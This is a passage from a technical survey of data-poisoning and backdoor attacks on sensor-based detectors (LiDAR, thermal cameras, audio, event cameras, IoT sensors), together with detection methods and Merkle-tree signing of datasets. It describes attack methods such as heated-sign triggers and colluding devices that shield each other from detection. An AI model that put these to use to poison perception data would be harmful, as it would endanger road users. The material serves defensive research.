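### From the scan file to the road

Parsons and Li conclude that their attacker only needs to put an object where a survey car will drive past. Their threat model also includes someone who tampers with stored scans during collection or distribution, and their experiment tested only that kind of access. They used software to add every trigger point in both training and testing. They acknowledge this and leave building a physical trigger to future work.

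There is reason to doubt that a physical version would work as well. The digital trigger has 1,000 points at any distance, but a real object returns fewer as it gets farther away. With the beam spacing used earlier, a solid ball two metres wide would return about 1,300 points at 10 metres, 320 at 20 and 80 at 40. The proposed object is a set of small reflectors on a thin dark frame rather than a solid body, so many pulses would pass between the reflectors.

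The copied points are also only millimetres apart, much closer than neighbouring laser pulses would land. This may matter less, because removing the copies lowered the median success rate only from 33% to 28% across all the settings tested on PointPillars. The digital points also have random intensities in the upper half of the scale, while the proposed reflectors would produce the sensor's maximum reading.

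The paper illustrates a device that it presents as buildable, about 40 centimetres wide with 30 reflectors. It would be much easier to attach to a bicycle than a two-metre cluster, but the success rate for getting people detected as cars stayed low for every cluster with a radius of 90 centimetres or less. The device is also designed to hide its carrier from detection, so it isn't evidence that the 73% result is physically achievable.

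MOBA and the roof-object attack have better physical evidence, but only for activating the backdoor. Both attacks used software to create the poisoned training scans and used a real object only afterwards. The radar experiment with aluminium sheets came closer to physical poisoning, because its poisoned frames were real recordings.

In a convincing test for LiDAR, researchers would put a real object on a few parked cars and record them with a survey car. Annotators who did not know about the experiment would label the scans, and the researchers would train a detector on the labeled data. They would also check the annotators' boxes, because if the annotators drew a larger box to include the object, or marked it separately, the detector might learn something other than what the attacker intended.

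### Defences and camera fusion

Zhang and colleagues added correctly labelled scans of cars with assorted objects on their roofs, so that the detector would learn to recognise loaded cars. When these scans were as numerous as the poisoned ones, the attack's success rate fell from 94% to 77%. It fell to 72% when they used only box-shaped objects, like the attacker's cargo bag, but a defender would have to guess the trigger's general shape to do this.

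The defences against BadFusion were even less effective. Chaturvedi and colleagues tried adding noise to the camera images, compressing them, and retraining the model in a way meant to disrupt the backdoor. The attack still succeeded 93 to 95% of the time against each defence. The MOBA experiments did not include a defence.

Parsons and Li discuss defences against Mirage but did not test any. They expect that filters that remove unusual points would also erase distant pedestrians, who appear as only a few points. A search for very bright clusters would also flag road signs. These concerns are reasonable for a physical trigger, but their digital trigger might be easier to catch, since a program could look for points that are closer together than the sensor's beams allow.

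Adding cameras may not prevent these attacks, even though a car with a plate or bag on it still looks like a car in a photograph. The best evidence comes from MOBA, which shrank boxes 95.9% of the time on MVX-Net, a model that combines camera and LiDAR data. The attacker had not altered any of the camera images used in training, but the false labels had taught the model to draw a small box whenever the LiDAR detected the plate. Zhang and colleagues suggested combining sensors but did not test it, and Mirage's experiments used only LiDAR.

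The camera may have helped more against the attack meant to make the detector miss the car. That attack worked 95.3% of the time on VoxelNet but only 58.3% on MVX-Net. The two models differ in more than the camera, so a fair comparison would need to test the same detector with and without camera input.

A separate camera detector trained on other data would not have learned from the false labels. It might catch Mirage's false cars, because it would still detect a pedestrian. Separate tracking, a similar defense, worked well against altered LiDAR datagrams, but that system discarded objects when the sensors disagreed. If a backdoor made the LiDAR detector miss a real car, the same rule could discard the camera's correct detection.

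## Poisoned thermal images

Annotators draw boxes around the objects in thermal images, as they do in LiDAR scans. The trigger in a thermal image can be a temperature. A signboard at 35 °C looks the same to a passer-by as one at 15 °C, but a thermal camera may show the first as a bright patch and the second as a dark one.

### From heat to grey values

Every surface emits infrared radiation with a total power per square metre of εσT⁴, where T is the temperature in kelvin, σ is a constant, and ε is the emissivity, the share of the theoretical maximum that the material emits. Skin, cloth and asphalt emit most of that maximum, but polished metal emits very little and mainly reflects its surroundings, so it can look cold when it is hot. A thermal camera records a single intensity at each point, which depends on both temperature and emissivity (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026, *AdvDyn*).

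Differences in emitted radiation within everyday scenes are small. A surface at 37 °C emits only about 29% more radiation than the same surface at 18 °C. Many programs make these differences visible by stretching each image's contrast as described earlier, which is called automatic gain control.

Most triggers designed for colour cameras would be useless in thermal images. A yellow sticker and a blue one at the same temperature emit almost the same radiation, so a printed pattern nearly vanishes. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (Hu, Guo et al., 2026) points out that fine detail is also hard to reproduce, because heat spreads through materials and thermal cameras have low resolution. That leaves an attacker with fairly large, plain shapes that are warmer or colder than their surroundings.

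### A heated sign as a trigger

*Physical Backdoor* (Yin, Lou and colleagues, 2024) was the first study of backdoors in thermal object detectors. The attacker in this study can edit the images and labels in part of the training set but does not control the training.

They tested two attacks. In the first, the attacker draws a plain grey block on a car or person in an image file, then deletes that object's box or changes its class. The trained detector should then miss or misclassify any object with the block on it. In the second, the attacker draws one block somewhere in the image and changes the labels of every object of a chosen class within a set radius of it, so a single block can hide a whole row of parked cars.

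The training images came from a driving dataset published by the camera maker FLIR and from the infrared part of another driving dataset. The attacks were tested on three common detectors, YOLO v5, YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN. The single-object attack succeeded 52.83% of the time with 1% of the training set poisoned, and 85.33% with 2%. Most of the other experiments poisoned 20%, a very high share. The best success rate in the main tests on image files was 98.21%. Both attacks were weaker on Faster R-CNN.

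Yin and colleagues also pasted in triggers from BadDet, an earlier attack designed for colour images. On single objects, these succeeded 29.72% of the time at changing the class and 45.35% at hiding the object, compared with 97.09% and 98.54% for the plain blocks. BadDet did even worse at affecting many objects at once (12.65% and 1.47%), but that comparison is unfair because its trigger had to affect the whole image, while theirs had to work only within a radius of 150 pixels.

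Even within the radius, the effect weakened near the edge. Yin and colleagues therefore used a smaller radius in testing than in training, so the published success rates leave out the objects that were hardest to affect.

For the physical tests, they used a signboard with an electric heater behind it, which cost less than $5. They drove an infrared camera through a parking lot and recorded the same route with and without the sign next to randomly chosen cars. The single-object attack succeeded up to 98.38% of the time. For the other attack, they fixed the camera beside the road, in the parking lot and at a traffic intersection, and kept the sign in one place. That attack succeeded up to 97.85% of the time.

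These physical results are better than those from most of the LiDAR experiments, and the recordings without the sign provide a useful comparison. But frames from a fixed camera are nearly identical, so a high percentage at two sites may represent only a few independent tests. A warm object next to a car might also confuse an unpoisoned detector. That seems unlikely with a plain rectangle, and running a clean model on the same videos would show whether it happens.

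As in the LiDAR road tests, the real object only activated the backdoor. The poisoning consisted of false labels and grey blocks drawn in the image files, and heat alone could not have changed the labels. If someone put a heated sign beside parked cars while a survey vehicle drove past, honest annotators would still draw boxes around the cars, as would a program that copied its labels from a colour camera. The detector would therefore learn to recognise cars next to warm signs.

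A clean-label attack might avoid this problem. If warm signs appeared only beside cars, a detector might learn to treat the signs as evidence of a car, as happened with Mirage's clusters of LiDAR points. No published experiment appears to have tested this with thermal images.

### Small triggers and clean accuracy

Poisoning usually reduced the detector's average precision on clean images by a few percentage points. The reduction depended heavily on trigger size, as these single-object results with 20% poisoning show.

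| Trigger's share of the object's box | Change in precision, people | Change in precision, cars | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | −0.6 points | −0.9 points | 97.98% |
| 4% | −5.6 points | −3.4 points | 97.87% |
| 1% | −36.0 points | −19.6 points | 98.09% |

The attack success rate barely changes with trigger size, but the detector poisoned with the smallest trigger loses 36 points of precision on people even when no trigger is present. Thermal images have so little texture that a tiny grey square probably resembles many ordinary things, such as a warm headlight or a patch of skin, and the detector may treat those as triggers too. A developer would notice the loss at once, so a practical trigger has to be fairly large, which also makes it easier for a reviewer to see in the thermal images.

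Yin and colleagues report that the poisoned detector also performed poorly on clean images when the trigger's grey value was near the middle of the scale. In their slides, they attribute this to the smaller difference between the trigger and the object behind it.

### Three countermeasures

The first countermeasure, pruning, removes parts of the network in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. The second, fine-pruning, prunes the network and then retrains it on clean images. The table shows results for one detector that the researchers had poisoned so that it would fail to detect objects.

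| Treatment | Precision, people | Precision, cars | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 81.7% | 95.4% |
| Prune 95% of layers 21–24 | 77.4% | 79.9% | 95.5% |
| Prune 50% of layers 17–24 | 26.2% | 42.7% | 63.3% |
| Prune 80% of layers 17–24 | 10.0% | 14.9% | 0% |
| Prune 95% of layers 21–24, then retrain | 23.2% | 30.1% | 12.4% |

Pruning failed because it removed the backdoor only by destroying the detector. Retraining on clean images should preserve or restore precision, but it cut precision on people from 77.4% to 23.2%. Across all nine combinations of layers and pruning, the retrained detectors had a precision of 19% to 27% on people and 25% to 38% on cars, even when pruning had hardly damaged them. The retraining seems to have gone wrong, perhaps because the learning rate was too high or there were too few clean images. The experiment therefore does not show that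 careful retraining would fail.

The third countermeasure, Neural Cleanse, which searches for unusually small triggers, failed here as it had on radio signals. It scored the two poisoned detectors it examined at 1.22 and 1.77, both below the alarm level of 2. The researchers had adapted it from image classification, where a model gives one answer per image. A detector gives many answers at different positions, so a method designed for detectors might do better.

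### The temperature formula

To match a grey block in a file to a real temperature, Yin and colleagues measured temperatures at points with different grey values in several thermal images and fitted a formula:

p = 1.4221 × 10⁻⁴ × T⁴ − 15.4760

Here p is the grey value from 0 to 255 and T is the temperature. At 30 °C, T⁴ is 810,000, so the first term is about 115.2 and p is about 100. The formula makes sense only in degrees Celsius, because in kelvin the same temperature is 303.15 and p would be about 1.2 million.

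The formula is just a curve that fits the measurements. It has a fourth power like the law of radiation given earlier, but that law holds only for temperatures in kelvin. The formula gives a grey value of 0 at about 18 °C and 255 at about 37 °C. If a camera spread the emitted power evenly over that range, a surface at 30 °C would have a grey value of about 153 instead of 100. The difference presumably comes from how the camera processed those particular images.

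The curve is also steep at the warm end. Heating the sign from 30 to 31 °C raises p by about 16, and heating it to 35 °C raises p to about 198. Wind or a weak battery could therefore change the trigger's appearance considerably. Chen and colleagues list heat loss and limited power among the weaknesses of physical attacks that use heating elements.

Yin and colleagues also used this sensitivity. They trained some detectors so that the backdoor worked only when the trigger's grey value fell in one of four ranges, such as 0 to 63. The same sign could then stand beside a car without effect until someone changed the sign's temperature. In another version, the temperature set the radius of the attack. In one example on image files, a black trigger affected objects within 80 pixels and a white one those within 160. The researchers also demonstrated both kinds of control with the heated sign.

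### What gain control does to a warm trigger

A fixed formula works only if a given temperature always produces the same grey value, and automatic gain control makes that unlikely. Yin and colleagues found that the grey values in nearly every image in their datasets ran from 0 to 255, and concluded that the scale stretches from the coldest to the hottest thing in each scene.

Suppose the software maps temperatures linearly to grey values from 0 to 255, and the sign is at 30 °C. In a scene that ranges from 18 to 37 °C, the sign's grey value is 161. If a car with an 80 °C exhaust pipe drives into view, the scale covers 62 degrees instead of 19, and the sign's grey value drops to 49. A backdoor that activates only when the sign's grey value is between 0 and 63 would switch on, although the sign's temperature had not changed. A backdoor trained on a bright trigger might stop working.

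Other cameras use histogram equalisation, which gives more grey levels to the temperatures that fill more of the image. In the simplest form, a point's grey value is 255 times the share of the image that is colder than that point. If 60% of the image is colder than the sign, the sign's value is 153. If the sun warms the road until only 30% of the image is colder than the sign, the sign's value falls to about 77.

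Conversion to 8 bits is a smaller obstacle because it would not erase a block that differs from its surroundings by dozens of grey levels. Gain control would not reliably stop every strong trigger either. If the scale runs from the coldest to the hottest point in a scene, the hottest object appears white whatever its temperature.

Yin and colleagues partly tested the effect of such shifts. They trained six detectors on triggers with grey values of 0, 64, 128, 160, 192 and 255, then tested all six triggers on each detector. They advise choosing values that transfer well, which implies that some do not. However, this test changed only the trigger, whereas gain control changes the whole image. In the physical tests, the trigger survived a real camera's processing at two sites, but the researchers did not vary the gain control or measure its effect separately.

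Researchers could test this directly with fairly little effort by recording the sign once in the camera's raw format, converting the recording with several gain settings, and counting how often the backdoor worked with each. Keeping the raw measurements would also help anyone auditing a dataset. An auditor can't tell much from a grey value of 200 alone, but a calibrated measurement of 35 °C on a road sign at night would be worth investigating.

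### Training experiments since 2024

There is very little evidence on thermal poisoning. The study by Yin and colleagues appears to be the only one to poison a detector that uses thermal images alone, and nobody appears to have replicated it. Dahme suggested relabelling pedestrians in thermal images as background, without a trigger, but this remains untested.

In *Object-Level Backdoor Attacks in RGB-T Semantic Segmentation with Cross-Modality Trigger Optimization*, Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned models that take a colour image and a thermal image of the same street and assign a class to every pixel. The attacker puts a trigger on one car in both images and relabels that car's pixels as a class the attacker has chosen. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the model assigned that class to 86.58% of the pixels in targeted cars. An unpoisoned model shown the trigger assigned it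 to 8.96%, so most of the effect came from the poisoning. On clean images, the score for how well the model's regions matched the true ones fell from 49.75% to 45.07%.

That experiment provides less evidence about thermal images than its title suggests. All the triggers were digital, and the researchers found that the texture in the colour image was the dominant factor. The thermal half of the trigger was a black-and-white checkerboard of 8 by 8 squares, which they kept simple because complicated heat patterns are hard to build. Finer checkerboards did not make the attack more successful. Testing the thermal half alone would show how much it contributed.

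Much more research has examined how to fool thermal detectors after training, and it gives some idea of which heat patterns work outdoors. Hu and colleagues designed a single wearable pattern of smooth, curved cold patches that hid people from detectors in 92.59% of physical tests. Chen and colleagues built a panel of 24 squares that change emissivity electrically while staying at the same temperature. A fixed pattern on the panel succeeded 76.55% of the time on average, and switching patterns to suit the background raised that to as much as 91.55%.

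Neither study poisoned any training data. They show that large, smooth shapes can survive a real camera's processing, and that an attacker could control a trigger's brightness without heating it. But their patterns exploit weaknesses the detector already has, while a backdoor trigger only works if the detector learns to respond to it during training.

General research on backdoors in object detectors also gives reason for caution. *BadDet+* (2026) reports several blind spots in how earlier studies evaluated their attacks. It also argues that data poisoning alone is insufficient for a robust attack, even at much higher poisoning rates, and adds a penalty to the training process. An attacker who can only edit thermal images and their labels could not add this penalty.

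## Finding poison in a dataset or a trained model

Someone who suspects poisoning can examine the data, the values a trained model computes from it, or the model's behaviour. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) sorts detection methods roughly this way. Each method relies on poison differing from clean data in a particular way, and misses poison that doesn't. Clean-label poison is the hardest to find because checking the labels doesn't reveal it. Most of the evidence comes from tests on small photographs, so it is only a rough guide to sensor data.

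### Labels, neighbours and outliers

The easiest check is to count the labels. Dahme's smallest attack on the Melbourne recordings cut the number of clips labelled "truck" from about 260 to 212. If trucks arrived independently, the count would typically vary by about √260 ≈ 16 between collections of this size, so a loss of 48 would stand out against a reliable long-run average. But real traffic varies more than this, and few projects have such an average. An attacker who swaps equal numbers of labels in both directions leaves every count unchanged, as does a clean-label attack.

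Another check compares each sample with its neighbours, as the radar gesture defence described earlier does. Deep k-NN, a defence from 2020, compares samples by their features, which are a network's internal values. It removes any sample whose label differs from the most common label among its neighbours.

Deep k-NN can also catch some clean-label poison. Suppose an attacker alters a cat photograph so that its features resemble a dog's. The picture still looks like a cat and is correctly labelled, but its neighbours are dogs, so the method can flag it. The method would miss a truck recording with a faint added tone if the recording's features still resembled those of other trucks. It can also fail when poisoned samples are one another's neighbours, as with the metal-plate gestures.

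*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) tested Deep k-NN against three clean-label attacks, each meant to make a model misclassify one chosen image. Each attack altered 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Deep k-NN found an average of 19 to 219 of the altered images, depending on the attack and its strength, and 46% to 91% of the images it removed were clean.

Outlier checks look for samples with unusual measurements, and sometimes need no model. *Temporal Poisoning* (Riaño, Picek and colleagues, 2026) studied event cameras, which record the time of each brightness change at each pixel. Its clean-label attack changed when these events occurred but not how many occurred at each pixel. A simple program that measured how the events were spread over time caught every poisoned recording for two kinds of trigger and 93% to 94% for another, with false alarms on 1% of clean recordings. But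 the researchers designed the program with these triggers in mind and warn that an attacker could preserve the statistics it measures.

*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) points out that outlier detection can't distinguish attacks from harmless but rare data. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) reports that training methods that protect rare groups also have trouble telling legitimate samples from poison. In a dataset that is 84% cars, a filter for unusual sounds might therefore remove the trucks and trams that the classifier most needs.

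### SAGE and verified examples

SAGE, Han and colleagues' own method, compares every training image with a few that someone has already verified, including some confirmed as poisoned. The standard set for CIFAR-10 has only 22 images, made up of two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones.

A network trained on a separate dataset converts each image into 256 numbers, and SAGE measures the similarity of two images on a scale from −1 to 1. Because this network never trains on the suspect data, the poison cannot corrupt it. SAGE then estimates the probability that an image is poisoned:

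p = (sum of e^(τs) over the poisoned examples) / (sum of e^(τs) over all verified examples)

Here s is the image's similarity to each example, and τ controls how much the closest examples count. SAGE removes the image if p is at least 0.5. With τ at about 13, as in one of the paper's tests, an image with a similarity of 0.5 to all 20 clean examples and 0.7 to both poisoned ones gets a p of about 0.57, so SAGE removes it. If its similarity to the poisoned examples were 0.6, p would be about 0.27, and SAGE would keep it.

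Against the three attacks on a single image, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and reduced attack success to 5% or less. It removed 769 to 995 images, of which 35% to 51% were clean. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, but attack success fell from 30% to 10%.

It is unclear how much of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came from removing poison. For one of the three attacks, undefended models scored about 95% on clean images, but models trained on data filtered by Deep k-NN scored about 90%. Deep k-NN had removed fewer than 250 of the 50,000 images, too few to explain a loss of five points. The defended models may have had a different training procedure, which could also have weakened the attack. Training on the unfiltered data with the defended models' procedure would show whether it did.

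The backdoor experiments all used the same training procedure, so they allow a fairer comparison. The table gives the attack success rate for four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10. Each attack poisoned 10% of one class, which is 1% of the training set. SPECTRE is a later version of the spectral method described below.

| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
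| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% | 89.2% | 89.6% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% | 93.8% | 56.1% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% | 93.8% | 76.1% |

SAGE was the only one of these defences that considerably weakened all four attacks, though a backdoor that works 46% of the time is still dangerous. Another defence, FLARE, kept attack success at about 10% or less but reduced accuracy on clean images to between 46% and 55%.

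The main difficulty with SAGE is finding the first two poisoned examples. Han and colleagues suggest that forensic inspectors could supply them, but also cite a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images that had altered features and correct labels. An owner who learns of an attack some other way, such as from a confession or an intrusion log, would be much better placed to find them. Han and colleagues tested SAGE only on photographs, and developers would probably need to train a new comparison network for radar maps or spectrograms.

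### Activation clustering and spectral signatures

Methods that examine a model's internal values depend on those values separating poisoned from clean data more clearly than the raw data does. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this on handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned. Sorting the raw images into two groups separated poisoned from clean images with 58.6% accuracy, while sorting them by the network's internal values reached 99.97%.

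Activation clustering starts by training a network on the suspect data and recording the output of its last hidden layer for each sample. For each class, it then reduces each sample's output to ten numbers and uses them to divide the samples into two groups. The assumption is that the network gives clean and poisoned samples the same label for different reasons. For example, it recognises a real speed limit sign by its appearance, but it classifies a mislabelled stop sign as a speed limit sign because of the sticker that serves as the trigger.

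The program always splits a class into two groups, even when the class is clean, so the defender still has to decide whether either group is poisoned. Chen and colleagues had the most success by retraining the network without one group and then using it to classify that group. If the network classifies most of the signs labeled as speed limits as stop signs, their labels are probably false. This test makes little sense for clean-label poison, because the labels are correct and a clean network should predict the same ones, making the group appear clean.

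The poison must also make up a substantial part of the class. Chen and colleagues poisoned between 10% and 33% of a class in most of their tests. Dahme's 48 relabelled trucks would be about 0.6% of the clips labelled "car", so the two groups might be near and distant cars rather than clean and poisoned clips.

Detection can also fail when too much of the data is poisoned. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that clustering detected none of the poisoned images when they made up 10% of CIFAR-10. If they all had the same false label, they would have made up about half of that class, and the method was designed to find a small minority. By contrast, *NCCR* (2025) reports scores above 0.98 for activation clustering against four attacks on the same dataset. A detector's good results against one set of attacks are therefore weak evidence that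 a dataset it passes is clean.

The spectral method also works on one class at a time. It subtracts the class's average features from each sample, finds the direction in which the features vary most, and removes the samples that lie farthest along it. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) reports that, in the original experiments, retraining after this removal brought errors on triggered images to within 1% of a clean network's.

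The assumption is that poison causes more variation than anything else in the class. If an attacker poisons a share ε of the class and shifts the features of those samples by a distance Δ, the shift adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance in that direction. Let σ be the largest natural spread in any direction. If the features naturally vary little along the shift, the poison stands out only when

Δ > σ / √(ε(1 − ε)).

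The shift has to be more than about 3.3 times the natural spread when 10% of the class is poisoned, and about ten times when 1% is.

Clean-label attacks often cause much smaller shifts. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the spectral method found no poisoned images in most of the tests, even though the researchers ran it only on the poisoned class and let it flag more images than they had poisoned. Riaño and colleagues tested the method on event-camera recordings. For one of their triggers, it found every poisoned recording in two of six combinations of dataset and network, but did not work consistently in the other four.

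In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to remove natural variation before looking for poison. Their method reconstructs each sample's features as a weighted average of 30 trusted samples from the same class, then subtracts the reconstruction from the original features. If many of the differences in a class point the same way, and the effect is far stronger than in other classes, SCR removes the samples that lie farthest in that direction.

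In tests on twelve attacks, four of them clean-label, SCR found at least 98% of the poisoned images every time. Each of the eight other detectors found less than 80% in at least one test on every dataset. But three of the four clean-label attacks did not work well enough on two of the three datasets to be included, so most of the clean-label evidence comes from the third, CIFAR-10.

SCR's average false-positive rate of less than 2% also understates the loss to the attacked class, where most of the errors fall. In one clean-label test on CIFAR-10, the rate was 2.44%, or about 1,200 of the 49,500 clean images. Because only the attacked class had raised suspicion, these all came from its 4,500 clean images, and SCR discarded about 27% of them. A loss like that would matter more in a truck class with only 182 training examples. SCR also assumes that the attacker targets a single class.

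### Rebuilding triggers and disturbing inputs

Testing a model's behaviour is useful when its training data is unavailable. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign inputs from other classes to that class. It treats an unusually small pattern as a shortcut built by an attacker.

This works only if the search can represent the trigger. It failed on the clipped radio signals described earlier, probably because clipping isn't a fixed pattern that can be added to a signal. The standard search also couldn't represent Riaño and colleagues' timing trigger, because it used patterns that stay constant over time. The highest alarm score on their three convolutional networks was 0.47, far below the threshold of 2. On one transformer network, however, Neural Cleanse flagged the right class in two of three runs, apparently because the poisoning had made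 that class easy to reach without the timing trigger. The search can't detect label flips, because they have no trigger.

STRIP blends each input with many clean samples and treats predictions that hardly vary across the blends as a sign of a trigger. STEP, the audio detector described earlier, includes a similar mixing test.

STRIP relies on the trigger remaining strong after blending. In the *NCCR* tests on CIFAR-10, STRIP scored 0.99 for a simple patch but 0.65 for SIG, a faint wave pattern spread across the image. On the event-camera triggers, STRIP performed little better than chance, even when the blending preserved the timing of both recordings. Riaño and colleagues explain that the clean recording's events hid the change in timing.

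### The provenance test

An attacker can often reach only some of the sensors in a set, which gives defenders another way to find poison. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues use this in *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, where they judge each device's data as a group. In their example, a regulator installs sensors around factories and trains a model to learn how different chemicals affect air quality. The manager of a polluting factory waits for a day when the air is expected to be very good, then releases a harmful chemical next to the sensors. The training data then pairs high readings of the chemical with clean air, so the model learns that the chemical does little harm.

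The sensors in this story work correctly, and each reading truthfully records what was in the air beside them. But the manager can reach only the factory's own sensors, so the misleading data comes from a few known devices. The test requires a provenance record for each reading that the manager can't alter, and proceeds as follows:

1. Link each reading to its provenance record and group the readings by a shared property, such as the device or factory.
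2. Train one model on all the data and another without one of the groups.
3. Compare the two models on data known to be honest.
4. Remove the group if the model trained without it is better by more than a set margin, then repeat the test for the other groups.

Baracaldo and colleagues set the margin by measuring how much performance changed when they removed groups of data known to be honest. They did this 20 times and used the average change plus one standard deviation. If the changes followed a normal distribution, about 16% of honest groups would exceed that margin, so a regulator with many sensors might prefer a larger one. When there are many devices, removing one device's data may barely affect the model, so the researchers recommend testing each device's data alongside 10 to 20 randomly chosen groups and repeating the test several times.

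The researchers tested the defence on artificial data and handwritten digits, which they divided among imaginary devices; the factory is only an illustration. In the main test on artificial data, ten honest devices supplied 1,000 records and two dishonest ones supplied 200. The defence needed at least 100 trusted records to be better than no defence, and with 380 it was nearly as good as removing all the poison. In another test with 300 trusted records, it improved accuracy even when seven of ten devices were dishonest.

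The test can also work without trusted data. For this case, the researchers split each device's records between training and evaluation, then judged each device using only the other devices' evaluation records. On the handwritten digits, this helped as long as fewer than 25% of the devices were dishonest. At 25%, it was no better than having no defence.

An earlier method, RONI, tests records one at a time. Testing whole groups makes the poison's effect easier to measure and requires far fewer models, roughly a hundredth as many with 100 records per device.

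The test does little against backdoors. Chen and colleagues explain that the defender has no data containing the trigger, so removing the poisoned group would not visibly improve the model. The test can also miss an attack that affects only a rare class if it compares overall accuracy instead of per-class scores. Grouping by device fails if someone alters the labels or preprocessing code for every device, though grouping by annotator or software version might then be more useful.

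Little subsequent work appears to build directly on the test. An IBM patent application, *Detecting And Mitigating Poison Attacks Using Data Provenance* (2020), names several of the same researchers as inventors. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) cites the 2017 version of the test, but proposes keeping altered data out instead of detecting it afterwards. Research on tracing has a related goal. *UTrace* (2024), for example, is designed to identify which participant in a joint training project caused a particular error.

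### Two devices that collude

Without trusted data, one malicious device can shield another from detection. Baracaldo and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple classifier that divides numbers into two classes. The correct boundary is 0, and most legitimate points above it belong to class 1 and most below it to class 0. To 200 legitimate points, device A adds 40 points at 5 and device B adds 40 at 2.5, all falsely labelled class 0. Training on the combined data moves the boundary to 4.54.

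To judge A, the defender leaves A's points out of the evaluation. The model trained on everything scores 89%, partly because it matches B's false labels at 2.5. The defender then trains a model without A's points, and the boundary moves back towards 0. This model is better on honest data, but it puts B's points in class 1, which counts as an error because B labelled them class 0. It scores only 78%, so A looks honest.

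The evaluation set holds half of each device's points, about 100 honest ones and 20 of B's. Marking all of B's points wrong lowers accuracy by 20/120, or about 17 percentage points. Accuracy fell by only 11 percentage points, so improvement on the honest data must have added back about 6. That improvement is the evidence against A, but B's labels more than cancel it out.

B can also frame an honest device by placing false points just beyond the shifted boundary. When the defender removes the honest device's data, the boundary moves even farther from its correct position and B's false labels start to count as correct, so the honest device appears to have been making the model worse.

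The remedy works because B's points are also poison, and the test detects B in this example. Once B is removed, the test can show the improvement from removing A. Whenever the defender finds a dishonest device, they should therefore retest all the others, including those they have already cleared or removed.

This raises the number of tests for k devices from about k to as many as about k². One round for the 55 New York microphones takes 55 tests. If each round exposed one more dishonest device, the defender would need up to 55 + 54 + … + 1 = 1,540 tests. At ten minutes per test, those would take nearly 11 days, compared with about nine hours for one round. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest starting with the devices whose data lies closest to the shifted boundary, since colluding devices have to put their points there. The example has only two dishonest devices, so it does not show whether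 the remedy would work against a larger group that protected one another.

### Trusted data and a poisoned test set

Trusted records solve the collusion problem because no suspect device can influence them. The methods differ in how many they need. SAGE used 22 trusted images for CIFAR-10 and SCR used 300, while the provenance test worked well with a few hundred records.

Defences that rely on a reference set can fail if even a little of that set is poisoned. Han and colleagues cite tests of five such defences, all of which failed when less than 1% of the set was poisoned. For one of them, a single poisoned image among 100 made the results worse than random selection. Han and colleagues did not test how SAGE would perform if one of its "clean" examples were poisoned.

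For sensor data, someone could build a trusted set by making new recordings, checking each label against video, and storing the results where nobody involved in the main dataset can change them. Rare classes require many recordings. If trucks are 2.7% of traffic, collecting 30 of them means recording about 1,100 randomly chosen vehicles. Training on clean data may also do harm. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean, contrasting examples can strengthen a backdoor in small models, but nobody has shown this for sensor classifiers.

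An ordinary test set is no substitute, because it usually comes from the same files as the training set. Suppose an attacker relabels trucks as cars before anyone splits the data, and the test set has 90 cars and 10 trucks, all labelled "car". A poisoned model that calls every vehicle a car scores 100%, and a model that recognises every vehicle correctly scores 90%, so the developer would choose the poisoned one. Per-class scores would not help, since the test set contains no clips labelled "truck". The provenance test would also fail, because removing the poisoned data would appear to make the model worse.

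## Signing each stage, and what signatures cannot show

Signing lets each stage reject data that has changed since the previous stage signed it, whereas detection methods look for poison in data that someone may already have altered.

### From four recordings to one signature

Suppose a project has four recordings and a spectrogram of each. A program first computes the SHA-256 hash of all eight files. For each recording, it then joins the identifier, the label and the two file hashes, and hashes the result. Dahme writes this as

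ℓᵢ = SHA-256(idᵢ ‖ yᵢ ‖ hᵢ(wav) ‖ hᵢ(feat))

where yᵢ is the label, the two h values are the hashes of the sound file and the spectrogram, and ‖ means writing one value after another. The result ties the label to one particular recording.

These four hashes are the bottom row, or leaves, of a Merkle tree. The program joins ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ and hashes the result to get n₁₂, then does the same with ℓ₃ and ℓ₄ to get n₃₄. It then joins n₁₂ and n₃₄ and hashes the result to get the root, r, which is the only value the project signs.

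Now suppose an intruder changes the label of the third recording from "truck" to "car".

| Hash | Computed from | After the label flip |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁ | Record 1 | Same |
| ℓ₂ | Record 2 | Same |
| ℓ₃ | Record 3 | Different |
| ℓ₄ | Record 4 | Same |
| n₁₂ | ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ | Same |
| n₃₄ | ℓ₃ and ℓ₄ | Different |
| r | n₁₂ and n₃₄ | Different |

The eight file hashes also stay the same, because a label flip does not change the sound or the spectrogram, so hashing the files alone would miss the attack. Dahme lists hashes of spectrogram files as a control that detects label flips, but they do so only if the hashed file also contains the label.

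The intruder can compute the new root but cannot sign it. Before the next stage runs, its program recomputes the root from the files it is about to use, compares it with the signed root, and stops if they differ. The program must get the public key from somewhere other than the dataset's folder. Otherwise, the intruder could replace the data, the signature and the key together.

The tree also lets someone check one record without having the rest. To prove that record 3 belongs to the signed dataset, the project supplies ℓ₄ and n₁₂. The checker computes ℓ₃ from the record, combines it with ℓ₄ to get n₃₄, combines that with n₁₂, and compares the result with the signed root. Each doubling of the dataset adds one hash to the proof. The Melbourne traffic collection has about 9,600 clips, which is between 2¹³ (8,192) and 2¹⁴ (16,384), so a proof needs 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. Correcting one label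 means recomputing its leaf and the 14 hashes above it, then signing the new root.

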